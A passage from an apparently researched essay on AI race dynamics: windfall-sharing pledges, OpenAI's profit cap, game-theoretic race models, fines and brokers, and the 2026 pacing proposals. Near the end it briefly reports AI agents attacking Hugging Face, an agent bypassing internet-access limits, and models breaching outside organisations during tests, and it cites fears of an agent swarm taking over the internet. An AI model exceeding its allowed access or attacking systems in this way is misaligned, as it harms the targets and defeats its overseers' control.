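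This reply gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. If the chance were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the same calculation would give a cost of about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues say that time is short for this reason, since a company that can see a windfall coming is less likely to sign. They treat a company's willingness to sign as evidence that it does not expect one. So the developers most likely to earn a windfall, whose promises would matter most, have the strongest reason to refuse.

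In return, O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain public goodwill, recruit more easily, and face less risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation. These benefits would begin at once, while the payments would come much later, if at all. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, offers a loose precedent. It made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

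A developer that refused to sign would miss out on the goodwill, but it could offer investors the full windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new investors other shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would protect the new investors by leaving less for everyone else. A company that kept raising money this way could end up owing very little.

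### Does a distant duty change anything now?

If a company thinks it has only a 1% chance of a windfall, a promise to share it may seem too remote to affect what the company does this year. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause is meant only for extreme cases and that other policies would have to deal with the rest. They also expect some benefits even if no company ever pays, such as calmer public debate and a stronger norm that AI should serve everyone. Those benefits would be real, but they would not slow AI developers down.

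Bova and colleagues give a better answer with a model in which the clause applies in every outcome where cutting corners on safety could pay off, so the likelihood of those outcomes makes no difference. But this assumes that the danger and the windfall always occur together. A developer could cause a disaster with a system that never earned close to 1% of world output, and the clause would have given the developer no reason to be careful.

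### Keeping profits below the threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a company might avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should bind the parent company and count the whole group's earnings. It could pay the money out as dividends first, but the law requires companies to allow for their debts before paying dividends. It could sell its AI business to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. A sale would therefore benefit the seller's shareholders only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to the seller.

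It may be harder to stop companies from spending money that would otherwise be profit. A company in the 20% band owes 20 cents less for every dollar of profit it turns into costs. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that signatories would always keep more by earning more, so they would have no reason to waste money. But a racing developer does not consider chips and data centres wasteful. OpenAI and Anthropic have earned tens of billions of dollars in revenue while spending hundreds of billions on computing, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). A developer could lead the world in AI for years without much profit to share, and the clause would make it slightly cheaper to spend its revenue on going faster.

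One alternative is to base the payments on the company's stock market value. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would be harder to manipulate, because shareholders would object if directors pushed the share price down. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest real example is OpenAI's former limit on investors' returns. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, in which case nearly all the gains would have gone to the nonprofit.

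OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor. In 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

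Limiting the winner's profits would reduce racing most when there are many competitors. But a developer that limits only its own profits has to compete for investment with rivals that offer unlimited returns. OpenAI's decision looks like an example of the investment problem that worried O'Keefe and colleagues.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, as its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. It received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% belonged to other investors and to current and former employees. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

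Under the old arrangement, every dollar beyond the investors' caps went to the nonprofit. Now the foundation gets 26 cents of each dollar, plus whatever the warrant brings, and the rest goes to the other shareholders. This restores most of the private reward for winning by a huge margin. But the foundation already has valuable assets and does not have to wait for an extreme success that may never come. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

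Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how likely OpenAI was to exceed the caps. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* puts the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can verify this estimate, but OpenAI's own expectations in 2019 suggest that the nonprofit gave up a great deal.

OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits, and its own board approved the new terms unanimously. All but one of its directors were also to sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware provided the outside check, negotiating with OpenAI for nearly a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that they secured safety commitments, including a nonprofit veto over new models, but that doubts remain about how fair the deal was. A Windfall Clause would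 need a distributor that shared no directors with the company, because otherwise the two could agree to weaken the clause in the same way.

### Who would receive the money?

O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor that spends effectively, answers to the public and is acceptable to companies. These aims can conflict. An equal cash payment to everyone would be easy to defend and leave little room for favouritism, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash.

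In Bova and colleagues' model, the choice also affects safety, because the more developers value the causes, the lower d is and the better the clause works. A fund run by elected representatives of the whole world might be the most legitimate option, but developers might value its spending less than spending by a foundation they chose themselves.

The most developed plan for a global fund comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Everyone on Earth would be entitled to a share, and payments would start with the poorest. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, it began turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. So far the trust is a research and publishing group, and Cheng describes it as a guide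 to the economic transition. The global fund remains a proposal, and no frontier developer appears to have signed a clause tied to world output.

Some developers have made or considered smaller promises. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026, and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, which Prospect thinks possible once it goes public, the pledge would be worth $50 billion. A gift of shares is harder to avoid than a share of profits, because it keeps its value even if the company spends everything it earns. But it would do little to discourage racing, because a flat 5% cut would reduce the payoffs of 5 and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma to 4.75 and 2.85, and racing would remain the better choice.

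Governments could also take a share without waiting for companies to promise one. Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* describes Senator Bernie Sanders' June 2026 proposal for a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. The same month, Donald Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* (2026) objects that this would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry.

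These plans would create national funds. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a private contract partly because a tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. Sharing between countries would need an agreement between governments. But Sanders's plan could discourage racing in a way that the Windfall Clause could not. A fund that owned half of every large American developer would gain little when one overtook another, and it would lose heavily if any of them caused a disaster. If its shares carried votes, it could press all of them to slow down together. It would have no such influence over developers in China.

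## Subsidies, fines and a paid broker between laboratories

The winner's profits can't be shared until a developer has won, but subsidies and fines can change what developers earn during the race. To use them, a regulator has to know which conduct to reward and which to punish. Much of the research on that choice builds on a simple model of a race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) described in *To regulate or not*.

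### When a race needs regulating

Two developers race to a finish line for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions and advance one step, or skip them and advance 1.5 steps. If both finish together, they split the prize. A developer that always skips precautions runs a fixed risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds played, so finishing sooner earns a higher score. The table gives the scores for a short race, in which the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way. A careful developer would score 1 if it won the whole prize, but against a careless rival it always loses and scores 0.

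| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Careless against careful | Both careless | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Assurance game |

At 70%, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to be careful too, but at 90% that threshold falls to 18%.

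To see which conduct would spread, Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that race in pairs, tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something at random. Most developers usually end up careless unless the chance of disaster exceeds 78%, even though careful pairs do better than careless pairs once it reaches 33%. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only between 33% and 78%, because developers are careful anyway when the risk is higher and lose more from precautions than they gain when it is lower.

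Retaliation does not help in a short race, because a developer that starts carefully and then copies its rival is already half a step behind when it first responds. In a very long race, where regular earnings matter more than the final prize, careful developers do well without help, and at some levels of risk Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more chances.

### Rewards and punishments

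In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can punish careless rivals or reward careful ones. A punisher slows its rival down, perhaps by reporting it to the press or refusing to work with it, while a rewarder speeds its rival up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Both the punisher and the rewarder lose some speed themselves.

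When the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, punishment usually works at least as well as reward. It can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. A reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If it adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, rewarders can displace careless developers once the chance of disaster passes 44%. But rewarders rarely last, because a careful developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none. A government subsidy would avoid this problem, since no competitor would have to pay for it.

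Below 33%, punishment that is severe and cheap to impose can backfire, because careful developers then beat careless ones even though everyone would have earned more by going faster. Rewards do not have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

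This advice may not suit advanced AI. A 33% chance of disaster is tolerable in the model only because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the developers earn. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, careless racing would stop being the better outcome once the chance of disaster reached about 17%. If it did them nine times as much harm, the limit would be about 3%. The case for rewards also depends on careful developers never causing a disaster, however fast they go. If they could cause one, a subsidy of computing power would be less attractive.

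### Penalties for broken promises

A regulator might not need to know the risk if developers could choose whether to accept the penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to be careful before they race. If either refuses, nobody can punish carelessness. If both agree and one breaks its word, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

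The scores in the table show why this can work. At a 50% chance of disaster, two developers that keep an agreement get 0.50 each. If one refuses, both race carelessly and get 0.38, as they would have anyway, so a developer loses almost nothing by offering to agree. At a 20% chance, they get 0.60 by racing and 0.50 by keeping an agreement, so they refuse and carry on innovating. In the simulations, voluntary commitments avoided the over-regulation that blanket punishment caused at low risk, and reduced carelessness at medium risk.

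The penalties are essential because, without them, a developer that signed and cheated at 50% would get 0.75 and leave its partner with nothing. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, some cheats survived. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which adds users who decide whether to trust developers, also finds that weak enforcement can let unsafe developers persist or even dominate.

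Han and colleagues think their scheme would need simpler legal arrangements than the Windfall Clause, because developers could use ordinary contracts. But enforcing a contract requires someone to detect breaches, and in their model they assume that a partner sees every careless step by the next round.

Evolutionary models are also an imperfect guide. Simulated developers find successful strategies by racing many times and copying the survivors, but real developers may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. People also don't follow payoffs closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were often careless even at the highest risk, and the researchers' evolutionary model fitted the results best when payoffs had only a weak influence on which strategies spread.

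### Why firms might launch too early

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of a race, when two rivals could each launch a powerful AI system. Let V be the value of the project if it is safe, I the cost of launching, S the loser's share of the value, π the chance that deployment is safe, and D the damage to each side if it is not. The expected payoffs are

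- (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for launching first, and
- SπV − (1 − π)D for being overtaken.

The expected damage is the same in both, so it drops out when a firm compares them. Launching first is better than being overtaken once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

But launching has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

With a cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and damage of 5, the thresholds depend on the loser's share as follows.

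| Loser's share | Firms race from | Launching is worth the risk above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 3.13 |
| 1/3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 4.17 |

With a loser's share of 0.2, firms that fear being overtaken launch at values between 2.08 and 3.13, even though they expect a loss from launching. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger loser's share closes it. Raising the damage to 50 leaves the lower threshold at 2.08 and moves the upper one to about 17.2, so greater danger widens the range without slowing any firm down.

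Fear of disaster can even speed up a firm that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose the loser gets nothing, and a firm puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80% and its rival's at 70%. It would start racing at a value of 0.63 instead of 1.25, because it would expect going first to prevent some of the damage.

Tan also proposes a kind of fine, in which a firm deposits money with an independent custodian before launching and forfeits it if it launches without an independent safety certificate. If the loser gets nothing, a penalty of 10, twice the damage to each firm, makes firms wait until launching is worth the risk to both together. If the loser gets 0.2, the same formula requires only 4, so sharing the prize lowers the fine needed. Tan accepts that no one could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and that a firm might willingly forfeit its deposit to gain total dominance.

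Tan too quickly dismisses voluntary pauses on the grounds that they leave the payoffs unchanged. For a project worth 2.5 with a loser's share of 0.2, launching first yields −0.4 and being overtaken yields −0.6, but both firms get 0 if neither launches. Even a firm sure of launching first should therefore wait if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will wait too. This is an assurance game, and the damage drops out of the firm's decision only because Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead. Tan accepts that monitoring could calm the race while a rival is far from being able to launch, but expects it to set off a sprint near the end.

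### A broker that charges for added risk

Tan's fine needs an authority strong enough to collect it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative. The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody has tried the mechanism.

A broker would match laboratories that could gain by sharing computing power, data or research findings. Kapelko argues that such deals are rare because laboratories struggle to find assets that fit together, agree on who owns the results and check that the other side keeps its word. The broker would do this work for them. Following an idea from the economist Arthur Pigou, it would charge a fee equal to the expected damage from the faster AI development. It would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

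Suppose that in Tan's example the 80% chance of safety comes from ten years of research, and that project values grow by 20% a year. Two laboratories with projects worth 1.5 each make a deal that raises both values by 10%, for a total gain of 0.3. By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings the launch forward by about a year. Losing that year of research lowers the chance of safety by about 3.2 percentage points. When the damage is 5, this loss is worth 0.16, which the laboratories pay out of their gain, leaving them with 0.14.

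As the research improves safety, the gap between Tan's thresholds narrows. With a loser's share of 0.2, the gap closes when the chance of safety reaches about 93%. Both thresholds are then 1.79, so the laboratories would launch at a lower value than before, but with less danger. Sharing the prize instead closes the gap by making the laboratories wait. If the loser gets nothing, the broker can't close the gap unless safety is perfect.

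### Where the broker could fail

The broker speeds up the laboratories immediately, but research takes years to bring benefits. If the two projects had been worth 1.95 each, the same deal would have raised them to about 2.15, past the point where firms start to race. Kapelko accepts that the broker would have to start work well before developers got close to that point.

Nobody can measure the right fee, because it depends on the damage a catastrophe would do and on how much a year of research improves safety. Kapelko compares the problem to estimating the social cost of carbon. If the damage in the example were 10, the fee would be 0.32, more than the deal is worth. The laboratories would sensibly call off the deal, but the broker would then have no money for research. The formula also gives a fee close to zero when safety research is making hardly any progress, because losing a year of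 it would make little difference, even though that is when the research would most need funding.

Money meant for safety may also pay for work that makes AI more capable. Kapelko uses a model to show that if too much leaks this way, no amount of extra business lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage at all means the broker can grow too large. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results have a low correlation with general AI capability, but admits there is no accepted test for research into how AI models work internally.

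Once the broker has introduced two laboratories, they could make their next deal without it. Kapelko proposes banning laboratories that do this from future matches, which should deter them if those matches are valuable enough. With so few frontier developers, others would probably notice a private deal. But the two laboratories could keep working together after a ban, unless competition law prevented it.

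The laboratories would also be setting their own tax, since they would vote on the fee and on how to spend the money, either directly or through delegates. A developer with enough chips and data of its own would never need the broker, so it could race without paying anything. National programmes could do the same. Kapelko expects export controls to rule out most deals between American and Chinese laboratories.

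A broker could avoid much of the added risk by arranging only joint safety work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives examples such as shared safety benchmarks and joint red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But laboratories would gain less from these projects, so the broker could not charge as much.

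## Promises to stop or slow down if rivals do

Fines, subsidies and brokers all depend on someone outside the race. Developers could slow down without an outsider if each promised to do so on condition that its rivals did too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made similar promises, and in 2026 staff and executives at several developers called for a wider arrangement.

### How a conditional promise works

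In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that slows down alone gets 0 while its rival gets 5. Suppose each developer can promise to slow down only if its rival does, and each can immediately see what the other is doing.

| | B races | B promises |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A promises | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

With conditional promises, neither side can be left slowing down alone. If B races, A gets 1 whether or not it has promised. If B has promised, A gets 3 by promising and 1 by racing. A therefore loses nothing by promising, and it doesn't need to trust B or be paid. Bova and colleagues used the same device when they suggested that the Windfall Clause take effect only once every competitor had signed.

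These promises work only if the developers can check on each other. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both race. A developer that cheats without being caught gets 5, and its partner gets 0. If the checks catch cheating immediately, which happens with probability d, both developers race. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4d on average, so the checks must catch at least half of all cheating for keeping the promise to be worth as much. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, they would have to catch at least three-quarters.

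An honest developer must also consider whether its rival will cheat anyway. If the checks catch half of all cheating, promising is better for A than racing as long as A thinks B is less than 80% likely to cheat. If being left behind means a loss of 9, as in the earlier example of two states, the limit falls to about 29%.

The wording of the condition can also make the promise ineffective. If developer A promises to slow down once developer B has, and B promises to slow down once A has, both can race forever without breaking their word. They can avoid this by responding to each other's promises instead of each other's conduct, for example by signing an agreement with a common starting date. Agreement is harder with more developers. If each of five rivals is 80% likely to join, and they decide independently, the chance that all five join is about 33%. An agreement that needed fewer members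 would be easier to start, but its members could lose ground to developers that stayed out.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an early promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

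OpenAI's promise would require a rival only to be ahead and careful, not to promise anything in return. If the leader believed the promise, it could take longer over safety, because at least one pursuer would not overtake it. The prospect of OpenAI's help might also encourage rivals to be careful, if they knew how careful they had to be to get it.

Competitors can't know whether OpenAI's promise would apply to them, because the Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". It also doesn't name anyone to estimate the chance of success, so OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if existing trends held for another year or two, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". OpenAI could accept his forecast and still keep competing,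 either because it expected to get there first or because it thought Anthropic too careless. When several developers are within months of each other, none may ever be far enough ahead for the promise to apply. Altman's reason for dropping the profit cap, that there would be many AGI companies rather than one, also weakens the promise.

A decision by OpenAI to stop racing would probably involve the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, notes that the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions, and that a foundation committee oversees those decisions. It is unclear whether giving up the race would count as a safety and security decision. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on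 the company's board. Most of the people who could make OpenAI stop therefore also have duties to investors who want it to win.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but OpenAI had published new principles in April that left the promise out. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, so Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* overstates the change when it calls it a "180-degree shift". But OpenAI (2026) described its work in June as guided by the new principles, and a rival would be unwise to rely on the promise.

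### Anthropic's promises to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

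Anthropic's old promise required it to slow down even if it had to do so alone, and a company under pressure would understandably want to leave such a promise. But Anthropic has now released itself from that duty when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It did not need any rival or regulator to agree to the change.

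In June, Anthropic's research institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors. Near the end, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" its own work if its leading rivals did the same and others could verify it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) draws attention to this sentence.

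This expectation is weaker than a promise, and its conditions are hard to meet. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

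Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would supply some of the missing terms. Each developer's models would be tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they had met agreed safety thresholds. No developer would have to wait for a rival to move first, because a failed test would start the pause for everyone. A court could treat such a scheme as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that laboratories already worry about this.

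Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection is partly fair, since a developer with no intention of stopping could safely say the same thing if it was confident that some rival would refuse. In an assurance game, however, even a statement that requires no sacrifice may help if it persuades rivals that the speaker would rather slow down than race. It is more persuasive if the speaker also spends money or gives up some secrecy to make the condition easier to meet.

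### What the employees agreed on

The employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about meeting that condition. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition.

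The petition had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing, which matters for any arrangement that depends on everyone joining.

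Seventy signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. They disagree about whether slowing down is already necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people will survive the race only if developers coordinate to slow it, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might soon be needed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought pacing could do more harm than good, because he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis.

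They also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown it wanted to cooperate on safety. Alex Zhao of OpenAI expected that American laboratories could coordinate, perhaps even easily, and saw an arms race with China as the much bigger danger.

People at AI companies want different kinds of control. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for immediate binding regulation, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people. Enforcement raises the same worry, since a body strong enough to stop every developer would itself be very powerful.

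The signatories all want the option to coordinate. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the petition would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and Jeff Klingner of Google made a similar point about staff in different laboratories and countries. In an assurance game, each side needs to know that the other would cooperate, and that the other side knows it would cooperate too. A public list of names can establish this better than private conversations, but most of the people on the list do not decide how fast their companies go.

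Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the petition understated the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. Both are probably right. The petition showed that many insiders want the ability to slow down, but not how many would support using it.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that it was time to slow down. In June he had called for compulsory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, but not for slower development. He went further in September because AI was helping to build its successors at a growing rate, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over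 the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving developers time to make their models safe, and said explicitly that training need not halt.

His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
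2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for its rivals. That step does not oblige Anthropic to slow down, but it would let others check whether a developer was keeping a promise to do so, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. Anthropic's June statement lacked a way to check this.

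For the second step, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints. A developer whose model reached a set capability level would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. A checkpoint is easier to verify than a general promise to go slower, because everyone can identify in advance what triggers the duty.

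Amodei attaches conditions to the third step that may keep it from working. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China would gain a slower American competitor, but it would have to accept staying behind. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

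Headlines about support from other executives made them sound more committed than they were. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea than pacing, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto reports, but only Altman is reported to have matched Anthropic's commitment.

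### What had happened by December

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking much more control over what evaluators published.

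"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the access is not fully employee-like, because developers still have intellectual property to protect. The developers also choose their own evaluators. Still, six people might be better able to check a promise to slow down than to do a full safety audit, because they would only need to notice a few large training runs, which would be hard to hide from someone working in the building.

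OpenAI began its own pilot a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. In the same month, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders learned something about Anthropic's speed from these findings, but hardly anything that would persuade a rival that it was safe to slow down.

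On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

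A law would remove both weaknesses of a conditional promise, since every developer it covered would start on the same day and a regulator could punish cheats. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. By early December, the two companies had carried out much of Amodei's first step, and the White House Accord had encouraged others to follow. The second step was still a set of proposals, and no group of developers appeared to have agreed on a common pace.

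### Slowing down alone

Some developers slowed down in 2026 without any promise from their rivals. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused further training and other work with tools on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had earlier breached three outside organisations during tests.

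These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop while others continue. They are weaker evidence that it would keep a conditional promise, because a company has its own reasons to stop after an incident. A repeat could bring lawsuits, regulation or something worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that raises its estimate of the hazard may prefer to slow down even if its rival races.

Anthropic's November delay is different, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. An earlier delay seems to have set Anthropic back further. The company held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a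 significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

No rival offered anything in return. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's shares rose 7% or 8% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors reward caution.

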